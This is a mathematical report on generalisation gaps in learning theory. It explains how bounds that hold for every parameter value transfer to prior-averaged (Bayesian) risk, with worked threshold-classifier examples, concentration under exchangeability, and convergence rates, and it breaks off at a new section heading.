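# Bayesian and minimax guarantees on the generalisation gap, and how bounds pass between them

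## What is averaged and what is held fixed when a learner's error is bounded?

Statistical learning theory studies how well a predictor fitted to a sample of data will do on data outside that sample. Its central results are generalisation bounds, which limit either the error on new data or the amount by which that error exceeds the error on the sample. Because the sample is random, these bounds must concern an average or a probability, and they differ in what they average over. A minimax guarantee (often called "frequentist") fixes the unknown source of the data, averages over the samples that source could produce, and must hold for every source in a given set, including the worst. A Bayesian guarantee also averages over the sources in the set, weighting each by its prior probability. The two can look almost alike and have the same number on the right-hand side, so their definitions need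 care.

### Training error, population error and the gap between them

A learner receives a training set S of n examples, z₁ to zₙ. In classification, each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label. The examples are independent draws from one distribution P_θ, where the parameter θ picks out that distribution from a set of candidates. The parameter may be a single number, a long vector or an arbitrary function, and Θ is the set of values it can take. The learner knows Θ but not θ. A learning rule A turns S into a predictor h = A(S). If the rule is randomised, every expectation below also averages over that randomness.

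A loss ℓ(h, z) scores the predictor h on the example z. Zero-one loss, the usual choice in classification, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Averaging the loss in two different ways gives two errors:

training error: L̂(h, S) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)]

population error: L(h, θ) = E[ℓ(h, z)], where z is a fresh draw from P_θ

The learner can compute the training error L̂(h, S) from S, but not the population error L(h, θ), which depends on the unknown θ. The generalisation gap is the difference L(h, θ) − L̂(h, S). *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) writes the population error as the training error plus the gap. This identity is trivial, but it explains why people want bounds on the gap. Adding an upper bound on the gap to the training error gives an upper bound on the error on new data.

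The gap is zero on average for a predictor chosen before the data arrive, because its training error is an unbiased estimate of its population error. When a rule picks h because h fits S well, the training error tends to underestimate the population error, so the gap tends to be positive.

The term "generalization error" has no settled meaning in this literature. In *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026), it means the difference between population error and training error. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization*, use it for the population error. In this report, "gap" always means the difference.

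The excess risk of a predictor h is L(h, θ) − L*(θ), where L*(θ) is the smallest population error achievable by someone who knows θ. If labels are fair coin flips, L*(θ) is 1/2, so a predictor with error 1/2 has no excess risk. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses a weaker benchmark, the best predictor in a chosen class. The two benchmarks differ when no predictor in the class achieves L*(θ). Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, use L*(θ) and point out that the error from a badly chosen class then has no counterpart, unless the family of distributions or the prior is wrong.

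### When gap, error and excess risk coincide

A problem is realisable when some predictor in the class makes no errors. Nokleby and Beirami (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models*, model this by assuming that, given θ, the label is a deterministic function of the input. They then show that the gap, population error and excess risk are equal for a rule that fits every training set perfectly. To prove this, fix θ and S, and let h = A(S).

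- The rule fits perfectly, so L̂(h, S) = 0, and the gap is L(h, θ) − 0 = L(h, θ).
- Someone who knows θ can label every input correctly, so L*(θ) = 0, and the excess risk is L(h, θ) − 0 = L(h, θ).

The equality holds for each θ and each training set separately, so it still holds after averaging over training sets, or over parameters and training sets together, and a bound on any one of the three quantities is a bound on the others. Nokleby and Beirami use the equality to turn a lower bound on excess risk into a lower bound on the gap.

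Both assumptions are needed. Suppose nature flips each label with probability η, less than one half, so that L*(θ) = η. A rule that still fits the training labels perfectly has gap L(h, θ) but excess risk L(h, θ) − η. In the extreme case of coin-flip labels on a continuous range of inputs, a rule that memorises its examples has training error 0 and population error 1/2, so its gap is 1/2 and its excess risk is 0. If instead the problem is realisable but the rule leaves some training error, the excess risk is still L(h, θ) but the gap is smaller. For example, a rule that always answers 0 when every label is 1 has gap 0 and excess risk 1. Tan and colleagues give the practical example of an untrained neural network, which does about equally badly on the training and test sets.

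A small gap does not by itself imply a small error on new data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, using arithmetic modulo 19. One class contains the 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀, and another contains the 361 cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. A bound on the gap that depends only on class size is therefore the same for both. If the true function is f(x) = x, the first class contains it, but the second fits most samples of three or more points poorly. Choosing a small class limits the gap but does not guarantee a small training error.

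### From a curve of risks to a single number

Write q(θ, S) for whichever quantity is under study: the gap, the population error or the excess risk of A(S) when θ is true. The risk of the rule A at θ is

r(θ, A) = E_θ[q(θ, S)],

where E_θ averages over training sets of n examples from P_θ. In words: hold the truth fixed, draw training sets again and again, run the rule on each, and average the results. For a given rule this is a curve, with one height for each value of θ. A mathematician can often work out the whole curve. The learner's difficulty is not knowing which point of it applies.

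There are two standard ways to reduce the curve to one number. The first is to take its highest point, the supremum of r(θ, A) over Θ, which is the worst-case risk of A. The second needs a prior π, a probability distribution over θ, that is, over possible data distributions. The prior-averaged risk is

r(π, A) = ∫ r(θ, A) π(dθ),

which is just the weighted sum of π(θ) · r(θ, A) when Θ is finite. In words: draw a truth from the prior, draw a training set from that truth, run the rule, and average over both draws.

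Each number describes a particular rule. Optimising over rules gives two further quantities, which describe the problem:

Bayes risk: R(π) = inf_A r(π, A)

minimax risk: M(Θ) = inf_A sup_θ r(θ, A)

Here inf is the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum if a rule attains it. The Bayes risk is the smallest prior-averaged risk that any rule achieves under π. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk that any single rule achieves over Θ. In both definitions, q must be the population error or the excess risk. Using the gap would make them useless, because a rule that ignores the data and always outputs the same predictor has expected gap zero at every θ.

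The two criteria can rank the same rules differently. Suppose Θ has two members. Rule A has risk 0.10 at the first and 0.30 at the second, and rule B has risk 0.20 at both. B has the lower worst-case risk, 0.20 against 0.30. Under a prior that gives the first member probability 0.9, A has the lower average risk, 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.12 against 0.20. Under a prior that gives each member probability 0.5, both rules have average risk 0.20.

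Majumdar (2023), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information*, describes the minimax risk as the value of a game in which the learner commits to a rule and an adversary who has seen it picks θ to maximise the rule's risk. In the Bayesian version, θ is instead drawn at random from π, and the best rule is the one a learner would choose knowing π. Majumdar calls this distribution "nature's prior" and regards the assumption that the learner has it as a strong one. However, the assumption is needed only for finding the best rule, because the average r(π, A) is well defined even for a rule designed without knowledge of π.

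The modulo-19 example shows how much the prior matters. Suppose π is uniform over all functions from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. Ebtekar and colleagues count 19¹⁶ functions that agree with three observed values, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each possible answer at any particular unseen input. Any prediction there has a prior-averaged error of 18/19. If π is instead uniform over the 361 straight lines, two examples at different inputs determine the line, and the Bayes risk drops to zero. The inputs, outputs and data are the same in both cases, and only the weights on the candidate truths differ.

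### The two guarantees side by side

A guarantee for every parameter value has the form "for every θ, the expectation over data is at most ε". A guarantee under a prior has the form "the expectation over θ and data is at most ε". Each also has a high-probability version, in which the quantity itself, and not only its mean, stays below ε except on some rare occasions. The name for this style is PAC, "probably approximately correct". Writing E_π and Pr_π for averages and probabilities when θ comes from π and S then comes from P_θ, the four statements are:

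| Guarantee | Statement | Random | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every θ, in expectation | for every θ in Θ, E_θ[q(θ, S)] ≤ ε | S | θ, at any value in Θ |
| Under a prior, in expectation | E_π[q(θ, S)] ≤ ε | θ and S | π |
| Every θ, with high probability | for every θ in Θ, Pr_θ[q(θ, S) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ | S | θ, at any value in Θ |
| Under a prior, with high probability | Pr_π[q(θ, S) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ | θ and S | π |

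The rule A and the sample size n are fixed throughout. All four statements treat the training set as random, so none of them is a claim about the particular sample a learner has collected. The fresh test example is also random, but the population error is already an average over it.

In the first and third rows, ε comes before θ, so the same ε must hold for every θ in Θ. This makes the bound uniform. A parameter-dependent bound B(θ, n) also holds at every θ, but its size may vary with θ, so a learner who does not know θ may not know how large the bound is.

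In the two high-probability rows, the failure probability δ is taken over training sets when θ is fixed, and over pairs of parameter and training set when θ has a prior. With a prior, the failures may therefore all occur at one value of θ. If that value has prior probability δ, the last row can be true even though the bound fails there for every training set.

Converting between expectation and high-probability bounds is routine when the loss lies between 0 and 1. If a quantity never exceeds 1 and is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, its expectation is at most ε + δ. In the other direction, Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean at most ε exceeds ε/δ with probability at most δ. This applies to error and excess risk, which are non-negative, but the generalisation gap can be negative, so converting its expectation bound needs a further argument.

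A bound can also take a worst case over things other than Θ. In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) addressed practitioners' complaint that bounds based on the VC dimension are too pessimistic. (The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.) They attributed the pessimism to three worst cases that the bounds allow for: the hardest target function, which they call "the minimax pessimism", the hardest distribution of inputs, and the worst rule among all those that fit the training data. Each of these assumptions can be relaxed without the others. For most of the paper, they average over target functions under a prior while holding the sequence of inputs fixed, which does not exactly match either row of the table.

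The word "prior" can also mislead. A PAC-Bayes prior is a reference distribution over predictors, fixed before the data arrive. It is not a claim about which data distribution is true, and it is not a π in the sense used here.

### Two meanings of "Bayes risk"

Here the Bayes risk is R(π), the smallest prior-averaged risk that a rule can achieve by learning from n examples. Majumdar uses the term this way, as do Xu and Raginsky. In much of the literature on classification, however, the "Bayes risk" or "Bayes error" is L*(θ), the error that remains when the distribution is known. Nokleby and Beirami call the prior average of L*(θ) the "oracle" Bayes risk. They also refer to the Bayes risk of a particular rule, which is written r(π, A) here.

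Xu and Raginsky connect the two main meanings of "Bayes risk". When q is the population error, the Bayes risk is the prior average of L*(θ) plus the minimum excess risk, which arises because the learner does not know θ. More data never increases the minimum excess risk and does not change the prior average of L*(θ). In a realisable problem that average is zero, so the Bayes risk is zero in one sense but usually positive at every finite n in the other.

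The infimum also depends on which rules are allowed. Nokleby and Beirami allow only rules that select one parameter value and predict as if it were true. Xu and Raginsky allow any function of the training set and the new input, so their infimum is never higher. R(π) here uses the wider class.

### A threshold on the unit interval

In the running example, inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the label of x is 1 if x > w and 0 otherwise, where w is an unknown threshold in [0, 1]. The threshold is θ, so Θ = [0, 1], and the loss is zero-one loss. Nokleby and Beirami use the same problem, with a uniform prior on w. Helmbold and Long (2012), in *New Bounds for Learning Intervals with Implications for Semi-Supervised Learning*, study its mirror image, with the positive labels at or below the threshold.

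A predictor that puts its threshold at v errs exactly on the inputs between v and w, so its population error is |v − w|. The problem is realisable, since the predictor with v = w makes no errors. The VC dimension is 1 because a threshold can give a single point either label but can never label the lower of two points 1 and the higher 0.

The midpoint rule puts its threshold at ŵ = (a + b)/2, where a is the largest training input with label 0 (or 0 if there is none) and b is the smallest with label 1 (or 1 if there is none). If the training inputs are 0.15, 0.42, 0.58 and 0.90 and w = 0.55, the labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, and the rule picks ŵ = 0.50, for an error of 0.05. Any w with 0.42 ≤ w < 0.58 would have produced the same labels, so the learner can bound the error by 0.08 but can't determine it. If w were 0.10, all four labels would be 1, and the rule would pick ŵ = (0 + 0.15)/2 = 0.075, for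 an error of 0.025.

The threshold ŵ always falls between the examples labelled 0 and those labelled 1, so with probability one the rule makes no training errors. By the equality proved above, its gap, population error and excess risk all equal |ŵ − w|. Its risk at w is therefore r(w, A) = E_w|ŵ − w|, where w is fixed and the n inputs are random. Its prior-averaged risk is the average of r(w, A) over the prior on w.

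Helmbold and Long show that if the learner knows the input distribution D, replacing each input with the probability that D puts below it reduces the problem to the uniform case, with some extra randomisation where D puts positive probability on single points. If the learner does not know D, the unknown is the pair (D, w), and the supremum runs over both. Helmbold and Long prove that for large n, not knowing D raises the best achievable worst-case error by at least 20 per cent.

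## When does a bound for every parameter value hold under a prior?

Suppose a rule has expected error at most 0.05 at every threshold w. If w is drawn at random from a prior, the rule's expected error is still at most 0.05, because an average of numbers that are all at most 0.05 is at most 0.05. By the same argument, any bound that holds at every parameter value θ also holds under a prior on θ. The harder part is checking that the same bound holds for the same rule at every θ, and not assuming independence where there is none.

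### The proof, in expectation and in probability

Let r(θ, A) ≤ ε for every θ in Θ, and let π be any prior on Θ. Then

r(π, A) = ∫ r(θ, A) π(dθ) ≤ ∫ ε π(dθ) = ε.

The first equality defines the prior-averaged risk. The inequality replaces the risk at each parameter value with its upper bound, and the last step holds because a prior has total mass 1. The same argument works for the generalisation gap, the population error and the excess risk.

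For error and excess risk, a bound that holds for every parameter value also bounds the Bayes risk R(π), since R(π) is at most r(π, A), the average risk of rule A under the prior π. Choosing rules whose worst-case risk approaches the minimax risk M(Θ) gives R(π) ≤ M(Θ) for every prior on Θ. Majumdar notes this ordering in passing. Chen, Guntuboyina and Zhang (2014), in *On Bayes risk lower bounds*, use it to bound the minimax risk from below, since a lower bound on the Bayes risk under any one prior is also a lower bound on the minimax risk.

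The rule A need not be Bayesian, and the same step works in sequential problems. In a contextual bandit, a learner repeatedly sees a context, picks an action and observes only that action's reward. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always picking the best action. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, defines Bayesian regret as ordinary regret averaged over a prior on the reward function. A regret bound that holds for every reward function therefore also bounds the Bayesian regret.

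For a high-probability bound, let F be the set of pairs (θ, S) at which the bound fails, meaning that q(θ, S) > ε. If the failure probability is at most δ at every θ, then

Pr_π[(θ, S) ∈ F] = ∫ Pr_θ[(θ, S) ∈ F] π(dθ) ≤ δ.

This is the first proof applied to a quantity that equals 1 when the bound fails and 0 otherwise. It still works if ε is computed from the training set, because F is still a set of pairs. But the resulting δ is a joint probability, not the probability of failure given the data a learner has seen.

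In the threshold problem, for example, one rule puts its threshold at b, the smallest training input with label 1. Its error is b − w, which exceeds ε only if no training input falls between w and w + ε. For any w, the probability that the error exceeds ε is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn). *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) uses this standard calculation in a proof about inputs that can change in response to the classifier. With 60 examples and ε = 0.05, the failure probability is at most e^(−3), or just under 0.05. The bound does not depend on w, so the joint failure probability over w and the training sample is also below 0.05 under any prior on w.

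### What the proof assumes

The bound must concern the same rule at every θ. When the true threshold is w, the rule that ignores the data and always puts its threshold at w has zero risk. But this rule is different for each w, so it does not follow that any single rule has zero prior-averaged risk. Under a uniform prior with n = 9, no rule has a prior-averaged risk below 0.0455, as calculated later.

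The bound must also hold at the same sample size for every parameter value. A rule on the parameter set 1, 2, 3, … might have risk 1/2 when n < θ and 0 when n ≥ θ. Its risk eventually vanishes for every θ, but at n = 9 its average risk is 1/2 under any prior that puts all its mass above 9.

The guarantee can also fail when the loss changes. Ebtekar and colleagues bound the logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome) of a universal predictor. On every sequence, the predictor's loss exceeds a rival's by at most a term that measures how much information the rival's code contains about the sequence. They then average this bound over sequences from a computable source to get a bound in expectation. This is the same transfer, with sequences in place of θ. Under zero-one loss, the bound for every sequence fails, because there is a sequence on which the predictor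 gets every bit wrong, although at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" gets at least half of them right.

The number ε must also be free of θ, and bounds can hide θ in quantities that look like constants. A textbook result that Ebtekar and colleagues review covers linear predictors, which multiply a vector of features φ(x) by a vector of weights. If the weights have length at most W, and the loss changes by at most G when the prediction changes by 1, the expected gap is at most

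2GW · √(E_θ‖φ(x)‖²) / √n.

The expectation under the root is over inputs from P_θ, so it depends on θ. If every possible feature vector has length at most B, then 2GWB/√n bounds the gap for every θ, and therefore also bounds the average gap under every prior. Without such a B, the bound depends on θ, and its average may be finite under one prior and infinite under another.

For the integral to be well defined, the risk must be a measurable function of θ, and P_θ must vary measurably with θ, so that drawing θ and then S defines a joint distribution. These conditions rarely fail for explicit rules and ordinary models (the risk curve of the midpoint rule, for example, is continuous). The total mass of the prior matters more in practice. A flat "prior" over the whole real line has infinite mass, so the last step of the proof gives infinity instead of ε.

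A bound for every parameter value can also fail to hold under a prior that is additive only over finitely many events at a time. Such a prior can be "uniform" on the positive integers, giving every finite set probability 0. Let θ have this distribution, let the data be a single integer N with the same distribution whatever θ is, and say that the bound fails when N ≤ θ. For each fixed θ, failure has probability 0, because only finitely many integers are at most θ. For each fixed N, it has probability 1, because only finitely many values of θ are below N. Averaging over the data first gives 0 and averaging over θ first gives 1, so a bound at every θ does not determine the joint probability of failure. Dubins (1975), in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, studied when a finitely additive probability is the average of its conditional probabilities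 over a partition. For some partitions, he found finitely additive probabilities that cannot even be approximated by ones with this property. Ordinary priors are countably additive, which rules out this disagreement between the two averages for measurable events.

Finally, the prior must stay inside Θ. Suppose π puts mass η on distributions outside Θ, where nobody has proved anything, and the loss lies in [0, 1]. The risk out there is at most 1, so

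r(π, A) ≤ (1 − η)ε + η ≤ ε + η.

The extra η can be close to the actual increase in average risk. The midpoint rule is designed for labels that go from 0 to 1 as x increases. If the labels are reversed, with 1 below 0.5 and 0 above, nine examples typically have their largest 0-labelled input near the top of the interval and their smallest 1-labelled input near the bottom. The threshold then falls near the middle and the rule gets almost everything wrong, with an expected error of about 0.95. A prior that gives this case probability 0.01 adds almost 0.01 to the average risk, which is noticeable when the bound is 0.05. More examples would reduce ε but would not change η.

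A bound that holds for π-almost every θ also holds on average under π, because a set of exceptions with prior probability zero adds nothing to the integral. Those exceptions can matter under a different prior. For example, if a rule's risk exceeds the bound only at w = 1/2, its average risk still satisfies the bound under a uniform prior, but may not under a prior that gives w = 1/2 positive probability.

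### Independent given θ, but only exchangeable under the prior

Proofs of generalisation bounds rely heavily on the examples being independent. They are independent when θ is fixed, but generally not when θ is random and unknown.

In the threshold problem with a uniform prior on w, each label is 1 with probability 1/2. Two labels are both 1 with probability (1 − w)² when w is fixed, which averages to 1/3 over the prior, whereas independent labels would give 1/4. Seeing one label therefore changes the odds for the next. For the mirror-image problem, *An Exponential Deterministic–Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (Li, 2026) shows that after k ones and m zeros, the next label is 1 with probability (k + 1)/(k + m + 2), so one observed 1 raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

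This dependence makes learning possible. If the training set and a fresh example were independent under the prior, the training set would not help predict the example.

The examples are still exchangeable after averaging over θ, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Conversely, de Finetti's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, every infinitely exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences, so assuming exchangeability amounts to assuming some prior over distributions.

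Inequalities for independent variables, such as Hoeffding's, can fail when applied directly under the prior. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent values in [0, 1] with a common mean differs from that mean by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). The fixed predictor that always answers 0 has a loss on each example equal to the label, so its training error is the fraction of ones, and the mean of each loss under the uniform prior is 1/2. Li shows that the number of ones is uniform on 0, 1, …, n, so for n = 1,000 the probability of a training error at least 0.1 away from 1/2 is 802/1001, or about 0.8. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly under the prior would bound this probability by 2e^(−20), about four in a billion.

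The fix is to apply the inequality at fixed θ and then average over the prior. At a fixed w, the mean loss is 1 − w, which is the population error of this predictor. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error is within 0.1 of 1 − w except with probability at most 2e^(−20). This bound does not depend on w, so averaging over the prior leaves it unchanged, and the gap is also small with high probability when w and the data are drawn jointly. The training error concentrates around 1 − w, which is itself random because w is drawn from the prior.

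Gottschling and Caprio (2026), in *Hoeffding-Type Concentration Bounds for Exchangeable Random Variables*, prove the general version by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each component of the mixture and then integrating over the mixing distribution. They show that the average of an exchangeable sequence stays close to its own random limit, with the same exponential rate as in the independent case. In their most extreme example, every term repeats a single fair coin flip, so each term has mean 1/2 but the average is always 0 or 1, however long the sequence.

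Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, recall that the covariance of two terms equals the variance of their conditional mean given θ. For the labels above, this is the variance of 1 − w, which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. They split the deviation of any statistic from its overall mean into a sampling part, at fixed θ, and a part caused by variation in θ. For an average, more data shrink the sampling part but not the part caused by variation in θ.

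Lin and colleagues also explain why the standard proof of McDiarmid's inequality fails under a prior. The inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions that change little when one example changes. Its proof conditions on the examples one at a time. If they are independent, each new example affects only its own place in the function. Under a prior, each new example also updates beliefs about θ and so shifts the expected value of every later example, which makes the function's expected value change by more at each step than the proof allows. For the gap of a fixed predictor, the part caused by variation in θ cancels, because the training error and the population error both move with θ. For a learned predictor, the expected gap at each θ need not be zero, but a bound on it at every θ passes to the prior as before.

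### The midpoint rule worked out

The threshold problem is simple enough to compare the uniform bound with the exact average. With ŵ = (a + b)/2 as before, fix w and write U = w − a and V = b − w for the distances from the true threshold to the two ends of the interval that the labels leave open. Then ŵ − w = (V − U)/2, so the error is |V − U|/2. The identity

|V − U| = U + V − 2 min(U, V)

reduces the problem to three expectations. Each comes from integrating the probability that the distance exceeds t.

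For t < w, U exceeds t exactly when all n inputs miss the stretch of length t just below w. This has probability (1 − t)^n, and U can never exceed w. The same reasoning above w gives V. Both distances exceed t when all inputs miss a stretch of length 2t around w, which has probability (1 − 2t)^n as long as t is below m, the smaller of w and 1 − w. So

E[U] = ∫₀^w (1 − t)^n dt = [1 − (1 − w)^(n+1)] / (n + 1)

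E[V] = ∫₀^(1−w) (1 − t)^n dt = [1 − w^(n+1)] / (n + 1)

E[min(U, V)] = ∫₀^m (1 − 2t)^n dt = [1 − |1 − 2w|^(n+1)] / (2(n + 1)),

where the last line uses 1 − 2m = |1 − 2w|. Half of E[U] + E[V] − 2E[min(U, V)] is the risk curve:

r(w, A) = [1 − w^(n+1) − (1 − w)^(n+1) + |1 − 2w|^(n+1)] / (2(n + 1)).

To bound it for every w, note that |1 − 2w| is the difference between w and 1 − w, so it is no larger than the larger of the two. Hence |1 − 2w|^(n+1) is at most w^(n+1) + (1 − w)^(n+1), the bracket is at most 1, and

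r(w, A) ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)) for every w in [0, 1].

The bound is exact at w = 0 and w = 1. At w = 0, for instance, every label is 1, and the error is half the smallest input. The smallest input has mean 1/(n + 1), so the expected error is 1/(2(n + 1)). With nine examples the bound is 1/20 = 0.050 for every w, so it also holds under every prior on w.

For the uniform prior the exact average is easy. Each of the three powers in the bracket integrates to 1/(n + 2) over [0, 1], and two of them carry minus signs, so the average of the bracket is 1 − 1/(n + 2) = (n + 1)/(n + 2). Dividing by 2(n + 1) gives

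r(π, A) = 1/(2(n + 2)),

which is 1/22, or about 0.0455, at n = 9. The transferred bound of 0.050 is about 10 per cent too high.

A second derivation of this average also shows that no rule does better. Under the uniform prior, w and the n inputs are n + 1 independent uniform points, which cut [0, 1] into n + 2 pieces, each with mean length 1/(n + 2). Two of these pieces make up the interval from a to b, so its mean length is 2/(n + 2). Given the training set, w is uniform on that interval, and its mean distance from the midpoint is a quarter of the interval's length, so the average is again 1/(2(n + 2)). An unseen input between a and b is more likely to have label 0 if it lies below the midpoint and label 1 if it lies above, so the midpoint rule gives every input its more probable label. Its average is therefore the Bayes risk. Since R(π) ≤ M(Θ), the minimax risk at n = 9 lies between 0.0455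 and 0.050.

Consider the rule that always puts its threshold at a, the lower end of the interval. Its error is U, which averages 1/(n + 2) under the uniform prior, twice the midpoint rule's average error. Li's calculation covers the mirror image of this rule.

### How loose the transferred bound can be

The bound of 0.050 is fairly close to the midpoint rule's own average risk under any prior. At n = 9, the rule's risk is lowest near w = 0.07 and w = 0.93, where it is about 0.037, so its average can't fall below that.

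Let the prior put probability 1/2 on w = 0.25 and 1/2 on w = 0.75. When n = 9, the risk formula gives the midpoint rule a risk of about 0.047 at both values, so its average risk is also about 0.047. A rule designed for this prior does much better, so the Bayes risk is much lower. The two values of w give different labels only to inputs between 0.25 and 0.75. If at least one training input falls there, its label is 1 if w = 0.25 and 0 if w = 0.75, so the rule can identify w and make no errors.

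All nine inputs miss that stretch with probability 2^(−9), or 1 in 512. The training set is then equally probable under both thresholds, and the posterior is still 1/2 each. On any input in the disputed stretch, each possible prediction is right under one threshold and wrong under the other. Since the stretch has length 0.5, every rule that predicts correctly outside it has average error 0.25, and no rule can do better. The Bayes risk is therefore

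R(π) = 0.25 · 2^(−9) ≈ 0.0005.

The transferred bound of 0.050 is valid but about a hundred times too large. This factor is 2^(n+1)/(n + 1), which grows quickly with the sample size n and is about 100,000 at n = 20.

A common explanation for loose minimax bounds is that the worst parameter values are rare. Chen and colleagues give the example of sparse linear regression, where the parameters that usually attain the minimax lower bounds have probability zero under any continuous prior. This explanation doesn't apply to the two-point prior, because the midpoint rule's risk is close to the worst case at both of the prior's values. The bound is loose there because the prior leaves only two possible values of w, so one well-placed example would identify the right one, whereas the midpoint rule uses its data to locate w among all the numbers in [0, 1].

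But the special rule does badly when w = 0. Every label is then 1, and the rule almost always estimates w as 0.25. Its risk is about 0.25, five times the worst-case risk of the midpoint rule.

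## What if the bound is different at each parameter value?

Many bounds depend on θ. If r(θ, A) ≤ B(θ, n) at every θ, averaging both sides over the prior gives

r(π, A) ≤ ∫ B(θ, n) π(dθ).

If the bound is uniform, this average equals the bound. Otherwise, the average may be infinite, or it may shrink more slowly as n grows than B(θ, n) does at any fixed θ.

For example, let θ be a positive integer with prior probability 1/(θ(θ + 1)), and let B(θ, n) = θ/n. At every fixed θ the bound is proportional to 1/n, but its average is (1/n)(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which is infinite for every n. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the risk can't exceed 1, so min(1, θ/n) is also a valid bound. Its average is finite, roughly (ln n)/n for large n, but for any fixed θ it eventually exceeds θ/n.

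An unbounded B can still have a finite average if the prior gives little weight to the values of θ where B is large. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) has an example. Each action is a vector of limited length, and its expected reward is its inner product with an unknown vector θ. A bad action adds more regret when θ is longer, so no finite bound on regret holds for every θ. But under a Gaussian prior, the mean squared length of θ is finite, and so is the bound on average regret. Apart from logarithmic factors, the width of the prior affects only the regret from initial exploration, and later rounds add regret of order d√T for d dimensions and T rounds.

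### Convergence at every θ, without a rate

If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and a rule's expected error tends to zero at every θ, then its prior-averaged error tends to zero under every prior. This follows from the dominated convergence theorem, which allows a limit to pass through an integral when a single integrable function bounds all the integrands. Here that function is the constant 1.

There is also a short direct proof. Fix ε > 0, and let G_N be the set of θ at which the expected error is at most ε for every sample size from N onwards. These sets grow with N and together cover Θ, so π(G_N) tends to 1. For n ≥ N, the error is at most ε on G_N and at most 1 elsewhere, so

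r(π, A) ≤ ε + 1 − π(G_N).

The right-hand side is less than 2ε for large enough N. The step from "together cover Θ" to "π(G_N) tends to 1" requires countable additivity, so the result can fail for the finitely additive priors discussed earlier.

The proof gives no rate, because π(G_N) may approach 1 very slowly. The earlier rule, whose risk is 1/2 when n < θ and 0 when n ≥ θ, has an average risk of half the prior probability that θ exceeds n. If that probability is 1/log₂(n + 2), the average risk is still 0.025 after a million examples.

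### A rare input with an unknown label

In a more natural example, the learner initially knows the label of every input except x₀, which appears with probability p. If x₀ is in the training set, the learner sees its label. Otherwise, the learner guesses the label by tossing a fair coin. The parameter θ consists of p and the label of x₀.

The rule makes an error only if the fresh example is x₀, none of the n training examples is x₀, and the guess is wrong. Its expected error is therefore

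r(p, A) = p(1 − p)^n / 2,

whichever label is correct. At any fixed p strictly between 0 and 1, this falls exponentially with n. Under a uniform prior on p, the average is

½ ∫₀¹ p(1 − p)^n dp = ½ · [1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2)] = 1/(2(n + 1)(n + 2)),

which falls only like 1/n². If the prior also makes the two labels equally probable whatever p is, this average is the Bayes risk, since no rule can beat a coin toss on an unseen label.

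The worst case is p = 1/(n + 1), where the error is just below 1/(2en). A larger p makes x₀ more likely to appear in the training set, and a smaller p makes it less likely to appear at test time.

| Value of p, or prior on p | Error at n = 9 | Error at n = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.0005 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ |
| p = 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.0000015 |
| Uniform prior | 0.0045 | 0.00005 |
| Prior density 1/(2√p) | 0.0068 | 0.0002 |
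| Worst p, equal to 1/(n + 1) | 0.019 | 0.0018 |

The average falls slowly because of values of p near zero. For small p, the error is roughly p·e^(−pn)/2, so its exponential decay begins only when n is around 1/p. A uniform prior gives probability about 1/n to values of p below 1/n, where the error is at most of order 1/n, so these values contribute a term of order 1/n² to the average. If the prior excludes values of p below some p₀ > 0, the average error is at most (1 − p₀)^n/2, so it falls exponentially.

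A prior that is denser near zero makes the average fall even more slowly. With density a·p^(a−1) for a between 0 and 1, the average falls like 1/n^(1+a). The density 1/(2√p) in the table is the case a = 1/2, which gives a rate of 1/n^1.5.

Under any fixed prior, the average falls faster than 1/n. This is because n · r(p, A) stays below 1/(2e) and tends to zero at every p, so its average also tends to zero by dominated convergence. But the average can come close to 1/n. With prior density 1/(p(ln p)²) on the interval from 0 to 1/e, the average is about 1/(2n(ln n)²).

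*Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning* (Antos and Lugosi, 1998) gives an example in which the inputs are the positive integers and exactly one of them, which could be any integer, has label 1. Input i appears with probability roughly proportional to 1/(i log² i), and the prior on the position of the 1 is the same distribution. One rule's error falls exponentially at every fixed position, but every rule's error averaged over the prior is at least a constant times 1/(n + 2)^(5/2).

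Slow rates can also occur at a single fixed distribution, if it contains infinitely many inputs with unknown labels. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares one learner in two environments. With K equally frequent inputs, its error after n examples is e^(−n/K), but when the frequency of the k-th input is proportional to k^(−(1+β)), its error follows a power law. If the learner guesses unseen labels by tossing a coin, the error is half the total frequency of the unseen inputs, which is of order n^(−β/(1+β)). The rare inputs affect the error at one θ as small values of p affected the average over a prior.

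### Which rates are possible at a fixed distribution?

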